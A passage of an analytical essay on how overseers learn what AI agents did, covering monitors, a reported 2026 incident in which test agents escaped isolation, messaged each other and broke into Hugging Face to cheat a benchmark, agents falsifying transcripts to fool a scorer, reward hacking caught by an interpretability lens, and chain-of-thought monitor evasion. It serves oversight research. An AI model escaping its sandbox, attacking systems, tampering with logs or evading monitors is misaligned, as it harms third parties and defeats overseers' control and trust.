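Of the four models tested both ways, only Sol did significantly worse live, so the results don't show that hindsight is always better. The later diagnosis also had an advantage, because the model had access to the whole run and the information that the run had failed. Across all 13 models, the best later diagnosis gained 51.3 points, but none of the differences between models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

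The supervisors rarely raised false alarms, and there is some evidence that this wasn't because they recognised the style of a stronger agent, which had produced most of the successful runs and none of the failures. To test this, Canale and Soulis gave four of the supervisors six more successful runs by the weaker agents. The supervisors didn't raise more false alarms about these runs.

Asking for approval only for irreversible actions could also partly relieve approval fatigue. The failing runs averaged 66 steps, so this would spare an overseer most of the prompts. But the supervisors here were all models, which don't get bored by repeated prompts, and the agents were making honest mistakes. An agent trying to hide something could behave quite differently at a checkpoint.

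### Being told what the agent did

Suppose a monitor with access to the system-level record reports to the manager that the archive script deleted the original invoices. She learns of the deletion from a sentence, so she doesn't perceive it. It is less clear whether she is reading an instrument or accepting testimony.

Some monitors are clearly instruments, such as a fixed rule that fires whenever a program opens a secret file and contacts an unknown server. The rule works like a smoke alarm, and the manager infers that something is wrong because such alarms usually go off when something is. A language model's flag is more like a neighbour saying that there is a fire, because it describes an event and depends on how the model interpreted the log.

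Philosophers disagree about why people may believe what others tell them. David Hume thought experience has to show that witnesses of that kind are usually right. Thomas Reid thought people are entitled to trust a speaker unless they have a reason not to. Reid's view is hard to extend to a monitor, because it is unclear whether a language model knows what it asserts, and it can't be held to account for a false report as a neighbour can. On Hume's view, the manager needs to know the monitor's track record whether its flag is testimony or a reading. AgentMonBench supplies part of that record, and judging by its scores, she should probably treat a flag about a real session as a lead to follow up.

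A flag that cites a tool call can also help the manager stop relying on the monitor's report, because she can read the call herself. Similarly, if a friend tells you there is a hawk on the fence, you have only her testimony until you look and see the hawk. The manager still relies on the monitor to pick the right entry out of hundreds. In FeedbackTrace, even the best monitors cited at least one correct entry in only 61 percent of sessions.

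When a monitor raises no flag, she can't check it this way because there is no entry to open. She would have to read the run to confirm that nothing was wrong. She could read a random sample of unflagged runs or use a second monitor. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues gave the same prompt to two agents and had more confidence in the result when they agreed.

Agreement between two observers is most informative when they are unlikely to make the same mistake, as with Hacking's two microscopes. In ReplayRCA, diagnoses of the step that the other models picked most often gained 48.1 points on average, compared with 30.5 for diagnoses of other steps. So agreement between models seems to be some evidence of where a run went wrong.

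## What could investigators recover after real incidents?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that requires agents to find and exploit software flaws, and had meant to keep each agent isolated. The agents found ways to leave one another messages and reach the internet, and they attacked Hugging Face hoping to cheat on the test. Most of what anyone knows about the attack comes from records that people and other AI systems read afterwards. Hugging Face and OpenAI each held some of those records, and until 20 July neither company knew that both were investigating the same agents.

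### What Hugging Face could tell from its own side

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, three days after the last action that the company later recovered. By then Hugging Face knew that an automated system of AI agents had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. It didn't know whose agents they were or which language model they ran on. They ran on OpenAI's own models in an internal test, which was neither of the two possibilities in the disclosure: a commercial model that somebody had tricked into ignoring its safeguards, or a freely downloadable model without restrictions.

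Hugging Face could work out what had happened on its own machines, but the evidence there would have looked much the same whoever was responsible, as with the manager's vanishing contracts.

Hugging Face gave a fuller account on 27 July in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to its summary, reprinted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. It recovered most of the actions from logs on an outside machine that the agents had taken over and used as a base. Hugging Face retrieved these logs while stopping the intrusion, matched the entries to commands and to submissions the agents had made, and compared them with its own platform's logs.

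The 17,600 actions are those Hugging Face could recover, counting each command or submission as one action. Fortune (2026) reports that most of these actions failed. The agents had encrypted much of what they sent, and Hugging Face deciphered most, but not all, of the encrypted material.

Hugging Face had AI agents read the log entries because nobody could have read so many quickly. The agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the attack commands in the log made them look like an attack. It then ran GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on its own machines. The disclosure gives no error rate for the agents' analysis, but the benchmark tests of monitors suggest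 it probably contained some mistakes.

Hugging Face also turned the reconstruction into an animated replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, which counts up to 17,613 actions as parts of a diagram light up. Because the replay is based on a text log, it would reproduce any mistakes in the log and any that the AI agents made in interpreting it, even though a viewer may feel that she is watching the intrusion itself.

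A reader of the log can quickly move from an action to a state of mind. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, told Fortune that whenever the intruder sent a destructive request to a cloud service, it used a setting that only simulates the action. He concluded that it was behaving somewhat cautiously and mapping out what it could do. The caution is his inference from the setting recorded in the log. A less flattering inference fits equally well, because an intruder might use the same setting to learn what a stolen account could do without attracting attention.

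### Signals that OpenAI did not act on

OpenAI had records that Hugging Face lacked, including transcripts of what the agents had written as they reasoned. It still connected its agents with the intrusion later than Hugging Face found the intrusion itself. OpenAI's technical report describes several earlier occasions on which staff noticed something:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
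- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced this to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop.
- On 5 July, after heavy activity by agents had made an internal service unavailable, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it with new restrictions and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

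Agents established a new message board the next day, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of it.

OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. On 27 June, the responders already knew the important facts, including that the message board existed and which evaluation it came from. They could not have found the attack on Hugging Face in any record, because it hadn't happened yet.

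That excuses them only in part, because even without foreseeing the Hugging Face incident, they could see that agents meant to be isolated were talking to one another. According to the report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not appreciate the significance of the messages in early July. So some people at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing, but the people who could have stopped the evaluations didn't understand how much it mattered.

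OpenAI says that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim after learning what to look for, and the report doesn't include how many harmless runs the monitor would also have flagged. An earlier alert might also have met the same response as the one in June.

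### How two investigations became one

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked the company whether OpenAI's data had been affected. Two days later, a security tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual account activity. The activity came from agents that were attacking OpenAI's internal systems and was not part of the Hugging Face intrusion. But the investigation led to an outside storage account that the agents had used, and on 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files there.

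OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion. OpenAI's report says only that this match made a common cause possible. Two separate intruders might have found the same leaked credentials, so the match alone did not prove that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Hugging Face then reported that it had also found the name of an OpenAI machine and the same storage account. An unrelated intruder would be very unlikely to leave both.

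Hacking's argument about the two microscopes applies here because the companies collected their evidence separately, so neither could have copied the other's mistakes. Hugging Face could not have identified the agents' owner as confidently from its own records, and OpenAI could not have known from the credentials alone that anyone had used them to break in.

The two chronologies still don't fully match. Hugging Face's first recovered action is from 02:28 UTC on 9 July, but OpenAI dates the first command an agent successfully ran on the outside machine to 08:30. Hugging Face also counted submissions, so its earliest entries may be failed attempts.

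| What the agents did | Trace that revealed it | Who learned of it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Scanned OpenAI's research network and exchanged messages, by 27 June | An alert from a security tool | On-call responders at OpenAI, 27 June |
| Gained administrator control of an internal service, 26 June | An outage and the alert that followed | Incident responders at OpenAI, 5 July |
| Broke into Hugging Face's systems, 11 to 13 July | Security signals that Hugging Face's software had correlated | Hugging Face, in the days before 16 July |
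| Attacked OpenAI's internal systems, 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity | OpenAI, 19 July |
| Were the intruders at Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July | Matching credentials, machine name and storage account | Both companies, 20 July |

No one discovered any of the actions in these rows by reading a transcript. OpenAI already had text in which agents openly discussed what they were doing, but people looked at it only after a side effect, such as an outage, gave them a reason to.

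### Six days with the transcripts

OpenAI then invited outsiders to study the agents' behaviour. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members, and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research joined them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in six days at OpenAI, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's reasoning and actions, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted on the main message board.

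They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Hugging Face's summary calls the intruder "the agent". The company had noticed that the commands came from many short-lived machines, but a single program can use many machines, and several hundred agents sharing tools and credentials can look like one agent. Like the secret that two subagents disclosed between them, the full break-in may not appear in any one transcript.

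Even the final data set lacked a small fraction of the agents' communication and activity, and the earlier sets were much less complete. OpenAI invited the investigators back partly because they had pointed out these limitations, and they revised their report substantially each time. One correction concerned the word "PHASEONE", which appeared throughout the messages. The investigators had read the messages accurately but taken the word for a phase of a large joint project, so they misunderstood who was doing what. On the third visit, they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had assigned work to hundreds of others.

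The length of the transcripts limited the investigators more than missing data did. They delegated much of the reading to AI agents they call "often-unreliable", and they estimate that this used about $400,000 worth of computing credits. The reading agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5 percent of the activity to Sol in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a shorter account of the same work. A model may overlook the kinds of actions in a transcript that it would take itself, and the investigators couldn't compare Sol's readings with those of the main model because they had no way to query it.

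Some of their figures also depend on the definition they chose and on how a model applied it, so the figures are not purely observations of the agents. When they had a model search for agents interested in tampering with their own transcripts, it found that at least 20 percent were. Earlier estimates, which used looser criteria and included some other kinds of tampering, were around 50 percent.

### Why did the agents do it?

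The transcripts changed the account of the agents' purpose. Hugging Face had inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. It had good evidence, since the only customer content they had opened was five datasets that seemed to contain challenges and solutions like the test's. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the program that scored their answers worked. Many had been given impossible tasks and were already confident that the tasks were impossible, so they were not looking for solutions.

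An agent looking for answers and one trying to understand the scoring might download the same files, so Hugging Face couldn't have told the two purposes apart from its records, however complete they were. Investigators can do so from the transcripts, provided that the reasoning in them reflects what drove the agents. Even then, the companies and investigators didn't reach the same conclusion, as OpenAI's report still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Both purposes were probably present. Greenblatt lists the search for particular solutions among the agents' other reasons, and the 700 agents needn't all have had the same purpose.

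### Records that an agent can influence

About 7 percent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, all on a small scale as far as the investigators could tell.

The figure is more likely to be too low than too high, because Wijk and colleagues know of falsified entries that the language model's search missed, including some by the agent that had started the message board. The cases they noticed were obvious tests. They acknowledge that more skilful falsification would have been harder to find, so their sample may consist of the clumsy cases, which makes the identical-record argument a practical problem.

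OpenAI's report seems to contradict this finding. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, whereas Wijk and colleagues say they were given transcripts in which agents had altered outputs. They hadn't seen OpenAI's report before they published, so theirs doesn't address the difference. The two claims might be compatible if OpenAI means that no agent edited a log after it was written, since an unedited log can still contain information that was false when it was recorded. But an overseer who reads that the logs were not affected would naturally assume she can trust their contents, and the investigators' evidence indicates that she can't always trust them.

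Agents also tried to change records of their past actions. Greenblatt reports that they altered some logs they could reach, but that these were not the source of the transcripts, and that the investigators did not see any agent edit that source during the period they studied. A successful erasure might have left nothing to see. The investigators are fairly confident that there wasn't one because messages on the board recorded a long series of failures, but the agents wrote those messages too.

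The agents wanted to mislead an automated scorer that they believed would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. They seldom seemed interested in deceiving people. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had not set up this check, but the agents' belief in it was enough to make the transcripts a target. An overseer who starts using a record to judge agents gives them a reason to interfere with it, which may make the record less reliable unless she also keeps it out of their reach.

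Independent records can correct a falsified one where they overlap. If a transcript shows one program running and a system-level record kept outside the agents' control shows another, an investigator knows that something is wrong and has good reason to believe the system-level record. But it is hard to find a record that was outside the agents' control. Hugging Face took its largest log from a machine on which the agents had administrator rights, so they could have edited it. Investigators can compare that log with the platform's own logs to check actions that reached the platform, but not attempts that failed on the way or went elsewhere. According to OpenAI's report, the agents also gained full control of at least one machine inside Hugging Face, so they may have been able to edit some of the platform's logs too.

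Outsiders happened to hold a third record. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* reports that a security firm's software had been cataloguing two public repositories where the agents left files during the attack. The software listed 544 files and retrieved 510 of them, including tools, command output and stolen data. The agents wrote or copied these files themselves, so the contents are no more trustworthy than a transcript. But the firm's software also recorded the upload times, and the agents had no control over that record. If a transcript omitted a catalogued upload or gave a different time for it, investigators could find the error by comparing the two.

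It would do so only for the 8 hours and 36 minutes that the uploads span, or 8 percent of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours, and many actions in those hours didn't pass through the two repositories. Outside those hours, the absence of an upload from the catalogue is no evidence that none took place. Hugging Face's platform logs and OpenAI's transcripts cover much more, and investigators can check one against the other for actions that crossed between the two companies' systems. Neither source is much help in checking an agent's account of what it did entirely within its own sandbox.

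### Two smaller cases

Discovery took longer in a case involving a government service. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal, and the company learned of it in August. For at least a month, OpenAI could not warn anyone or look for other agents doing the same.

Opening a file doesn't change it, so someone who looked at the portal's files afterwards would see nothing out of place. A log of requests to the portal could show that a visitor had opened the files, but it might not show that the visitor was an AI agent. The agent's trajectory could contain the request, but a reader would also have to know that the files weren't public, which the address in a tool call doesn't necessarily reveal.

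In a case that OpenAI disclosed in September, an agent uploaded data to a public site so it would have a link to cite. This purpose required a visible trace, because a link works as a citation only if someone can follow it.

Such a trace can mislead a reader more than a missing one would. People check citations because a source normally exists independently of whoever cites it. An overseer who followed a link like this one would find the data where the agent said it was and might count the page as outside support for the agent's claim. She would need the page's upload history or the agent's own log to discover that the agent had put the data there.

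## Does looking inside the model show the action itself?

OpenAI's transcripts let investigators read the agents' stated reasoning, but a developer with access to the model can also examine the numbers it computes. If an action is an inner event, as Hornsby once held, the overseer might find it in those numbers.

### From the computation to the page

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce each token, it converts the text so far into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them in a series of layers. The last layer scores every token in the model's vocabulary. The software then uses these scores to pick a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

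The chain of thought is text produced this way. Between the computation and an overseer's understanding of it, there are up to three steps:

1. Picking a token discards nearly everything in the activations, including how close the other candidates came.
2. The provider may replace the text with a summary, as OpenAI does in Codex. Anthropic has a setting that returns the raw text, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, warn that a summary can drop hesitation and backtracking, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.
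3. The overseer infers from the text what led the model to act.

Reading activations requires more translation. One recent tool is the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It turns activations into words. The researchers first record the activation $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ and one position in the text. They then estimate how a small change in an activation at that layer would affect the model's present and later output, on average over 1,000 prompts. This gives a matrix $J_\ell$, which stands in for all the remaining layers:

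$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $W_U$ is the model's last step, which converts numbers into a score for each token, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens form a list of words that the activation tends to make the model say at some point. A person chooses which layers and positions to look at and works out what the words mean together. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) describes the lens's target as information that the model doesn't output but could if asked.

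For example, Gurnee and colleagues gave a model the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, such swaps produced the intended answer 70 percent of the time across 50 prompts of this kind.

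### Reaching the action before its effects

On Hornsby's early view, an AI agent's action would be part of the model's computation, which engineers can record. They could then record the action before there was a tool call for an overseer to approve.

In one of Gurnee and colleagues' cases, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code, so it inserted one and presented it as a discovery. The lens showed "fake" at the verb "add", before the model had written any word suggesting deception. In another case, the model had to improve a system's performance but edited the file of scores instead, and the lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. An overseer reading the trajectory would see that the agent was editing a file, and the lens gave a clue during the edit to what kind of edit it was.

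The swaps strengthen this case because they resemble what Hacking's microscope users do when they interfere with a cell and watch it change. The lens also meets Walton's conditions for seeing through a record fairly well. Its output doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs about the run, and its wrong answers can be close in meaning to the right one. When a model had to count the 40 characters in a line silently, the lens showed "forty" alongside 39, 41 and 43.

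An overseer who looks inside the model sees at most its computation. She sees the action only if the action is identical to that computation, which is hard to accept because the same computation can precede either a successful deletion or a refused one.

### Represented, reported and done

Researchers can most cleanly test how readings from inside a model relate to its behaviour when they know everything about the agent's surroundings. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, move around a 9-by-9 grid drawn in text. It had to collect a key, get through a locked door and reach a goal. At every step, it saw the whole grid, reasoned in writing and chose one of four moves. The grid follows fixed rules, so the researchers always knew where the agent was and what each move would do. They collected 200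 runs containing 3,194 moves.

They compared the moves with the outputs of probes and with the model's answers to separate questions, such as whether the cell to its left was a wall. The probes were small classifiers trained to predict from the activations where the agent was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open.

To measure how well a move $a$ fitted what the probes found, they calculated a belief-action gap:

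$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\big[g(T(s,a))\big]$$

In this formula, $q$ is the probabilities the probes give to each possible state of the grid, $T(s,a)$ is the state a move leads to, and $g$ is the value the agent seems to place on a state, which the researchers estimated from the agent's choices. The gap is zero if no other move looks better given those beliefs and values.

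| Measure | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Probe correct about having the key | 100% | 89.5% |
| Probe correct about the door | 100% | 88.6% |
| Probe correct about the exact position | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Probe's position at most one cell out | 95.5% | 60.8% |
| Average belief-action gap, all moves | 0.467 | 0.268 |

After reasoning, the agent's moves matched its decoded beliefs more closely, even though those beliefs became harder to decode. So an overseer couldn't assume that an agent's beliefs are easiest to decode just before it acts. However, some of the apparent mismatch between beliefs and moves could be error in the estimates. After reasoning, the estimated values predicted only 45.2 percent of moves from new states, compared with about 25 percent for random guessing among four moves.

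The clearest cases don't require an estimate of value. Okcu and colleagues examined three moves in which the agent walked into a wall. When asked separately, the model correctly answered each time that the way was blocked. In another comparison, covering 15 states, asking the model was more accurate than looking inside it. Its answers about neighbouring walls were all correct, while the probes were right about the wall on the left in only 73.3 percent of cases.

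That doesn't make the answers a better record of what went into the move. Each question starts a new computation, which may bring out information the agent didn't use when it moved. Pochampally's models similarly asked their users less often when acting than when judging the same action. An overseer who questions a model after an incident may learn what it can work out now rather than what it used when it acted.

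### When did the agent choose?

If choosing a move is an inner event, it should be possible to say roughly when it happens. Okcu and colleagues looked for that moment in 1,276 moves by cutting off the model's reasoning at many points and forcing it to answer. They defined commitment as the point after which the forced answer never changed.

The median commitment came 49 percent of the way through the reasoning. In 753 of the moves, the text also contained an identifiable conclusion, and the forced answer had nearly always settled before that conclusion appeared, with a median lead of 523 tokens. Someone reading along could therefore think the agent was still weighing its options when its answer had already settled.

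The agent's preferred move changed six times on average before commitment, though, and the chance of another change declined gradually. It would therefore be wrong to picture a hidden decision followed by pages of pretended reasoning. The commitment point could only be identified afterwards, because it depends on what came later. A forced answer shows what the agent would have done if stopped there, which isn't quite the same as what it had decided.

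The written reasoning also affected the choice. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the second-favourite move was correct, the model switched to it every time if the move it would otherwise have made had a probability below 0.7 at that point, and 62.5 percent of the time if that probability was at least 0.95. Pushing the activations towards a chosen move produced that move in only 3.6 percent of cases, no better than pushing them in a random direction, even though a classifier could predict fairly well from the same activations how decided the model was. Other edits might work better, as Gurnee and colleagues' swaps did on different tasks, but the result means that an accurate reading of the activations doesn't necessarily identify the part of the computation that produces the action. This study gave stronger evidence that the chain of thought was part of how the agent chose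 than that the edited activations were.

### What a list of words leaves out

The lens outputs a list of words without grammar, and the same word can mean different things. "Fake" appeared when Opus 4.6 was inventing a bug. It also appeared when Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results and seemed to recognise them as an attack, and when Sonnet 4.5 read a test scenario that wasn't real. An overseer couldn't tell from "fake" alone whether the agent was deceiving somebody or had noticed that somebody was deceiving it, and would have to infer that from the transcript.

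In another example, the lens showed "hiding" at the start of a tool call, before the tool returned an incorrect result that the model silently replaced with the right one. Because the word appeared before the incorrect result did, it probably didn't reflect a plan to conceal the replacement. Gurnee and colleagues attribute it to the model's instructions, which described tool calls as private.

The lens also misses a great deal. The combinations of word directions it picks out account for at most 10 percent of the variation in the activations. It covers only concepts that a single token can name, and its output in roughly the first third of the layers is mostly noise. More importantly for an overseer, some behaviour doesn't seem to depend on these words at all. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while a model was handling a Spanish passage, and asked it to name an author who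 wrote in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that sufficiently practised misbehaviour might bypass the lens in the same way.

Probes have a different weakness: they may only detect what the model wrote, not its inner workings. Li and colleagues tested probes on a model that was checking code for security flaws. They fed the model its own earlier reasoning and trained probes to detect from its activations whether that reasoning identified a vulnerability, traced the flow of data or assessed how easily someone could exploit the flaw. The probes did well, but classifiers that read only the text did about as well.

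### Plans that came to nothing, and an upload nobody planned

An overseer who correctly reads a model's plan can still mispredict its action. Gurnee and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.5 in a scenario where an assistant with access to a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and intends to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage", "threatening" and "solution", which could lead an overseer to predict blackmail. The model never attempted it in 180 runs, 30 for each of six versions of the scenario.

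The words were meaningful. When researchers suppressed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and similar words, which seemed to reflect the model's recognition that this was a test, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. But the lens can also show a model considering a crime that it doesn't commit.

The lens reading sometimes conflicts with the model's behaviour. Researchers wrote the start of some of Sonnet 4.5's answers so that the model appeared to choose an option it had earlier rejected. The lens then showed a strong "BUT", yet the model went on to argue for that option in 88 percent of cases. An overseer would therefore need to read the answer to know what the model argued.

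In the invoice run, the upload happened in a script that the agent never read. If the script had only packed the invoices, the model would have received the same inputs and, given the same random token choices, computed the same activations. By the recovery condition, nobody could learn of the upload from those activations, even with a complete record of them and a perfect tool for reading them.

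### How far can overseers rely on chains of thought?

Most overseers have no access to activations, so in practice they rely on the chain of thought for evidence from inside the model. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) sets out five conditions for relying on it. The model must need a chain of thought for complex reasoning, people must be able to read it, and it must reflect the actual computation. A monitor must also catch harmful behaviour with it, and do better than it would from actions alone.

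OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports measurements relevant to several of these conditions. In each test, GPT-6 Astra did a task, and a monitor based on GPT-5.6 Sol answered a question about Astra's behavior, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer or whether it had cheated on a coding task. OpenAI gave the monitor the chain of thought alone, the actions and final output alone, or everything. It then compared the monitor's verdicts with labels from a separate grader, using a score that reflects both how well the monitor detected real cases and how well it ruled out the others.

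Monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors limited to actions. But even with full access, they did worse with Astra than with Sol at most reasoning lengths. Action-only monitors did better with Astra, though OpenAI attributes some of that improvement to quirks of the tests.

OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter chains of thought, some empty or nearly empty, that often left out the evidence a monitor needed. At longer lengths, Astra mostly caught up, except in two of the tests. In one of these, on health questions, a change the testers introduced shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave what looked like an independent reason for them. Compared with Sol, Astra revealed less about this influence in its chain of thought, which was supposed to be closer to the computation, and more in its final answers, which acknowledged the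 change more often.

A model's chain of thought can also be only loosely related to the computation that produces its answer. OpenAI asked models to follow instructions about the form or content of their chains of thought. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9 percent of cases, compared with 16.1 percent for Sol. In one example, Astra filled its chain of thought with descriptions of sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, as instructed, and still answered an unrelated trivia question correctly. The text didn't describe the computation that found the answer. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when told to.

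Chains of thought may still be useful to overseers despite these results. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites evidence that monitoring works better when the decisive information shapes the intermediate reasoning than when it mainly affects the final answer. Monitoring should therefore work better on a long task that the model can't do without writing things down than on a quick choice. But models may come to need less writing. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts' alarm at reports that Astra passes its activations repeatedly through the same layers, which would let it reason more without words. Their main fear was that other companies would take the technique further. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the design.

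A reader can misjudge a model's reasoning even when the full text is available. In Li and colleagues' security study, three language models judged whether another model's analysis of some code was correct, partly correct or incorrect. The judges saw the code, the full reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. They matched the human label 42 percent of the time, while always answering "correct" would have scored 53 percent. In the researchers' other study, a monitor reliably detected when a hint had changed a model's answer, but so did a simple rule based only on the final answer, so the monitor's success doesn't show whether the chain of thought helped.

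Outsiders can't easily compare the large developers on any of this. Davies and Bearman found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published some, but not all, of the relevant measures. Google DeepMind has said that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors, though its chain of thought remains legible.

### Checking a reading against what happened

Gurnee and colleagues mostly tested the lens against the model's own later words. For instance, they asked the model to think of a sport and compared the lens's output with the sport it named. This is good evidence that the lens picks up what a model is about to say, but not that an agent did what a reading suggests. To confirm the action, an overseer needs a record of it that doesn't come from the model.

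Suppose the manager thinks the lens can warn her that an agent is about to delete files. She should write down what she predicts from each reading before she looks at the outcome, since a word like "fake" can seem to fit almost any outcome once she knows it, and then compare her predictions with a system-level record that the agent can't edit.

| | The record shows a deletion | The record shows no deletion |
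|---|---|---|
| **The reading suggests a plan to delete** | The prediction was right, provided the agent's call led to the deletion | The model dropped the plan, the system refused the command, or the manager misread the words |
| **The reading suggests no such plan** | The lens missed the plan, or a script deleted files without the model having any information about it | The two agree, as they would in most runs even if the lens were useless |

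She needs enough runs to fill all four cells, and she needs to compare her results with those of a monitor that reads only the tool calls. If that monitor does just as well, she has learned nothing more about deletions by looking inside the model, though doing so might still help to explain them.

The grid world comes close to this standard because its rules determine what every move did. OpenAI's tests come fairly close too, but they show that a separate label isn't always enough, because people must first agree on which action to check the reading against. In one test of whether Astra had sought confirmation before acting, most of the monitor's apparent misses at longer lengths turned out to be disagreements with the grader. Some were about which file operation had needed confirmation.

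The invoice run belongs in the lower left cell. To test which of the two explanations there is correct, the manager could repeat the run in a copy of the folder with no outside connection, this time having the agent read the script before running it. If words about uploading or deleting then appeared in the lens, their absence from the first run would be some evidence that the model had no information about what the script would do. She would then have more reason to look for whoever left the script in the folder than to suspect the agent of planning the upload.
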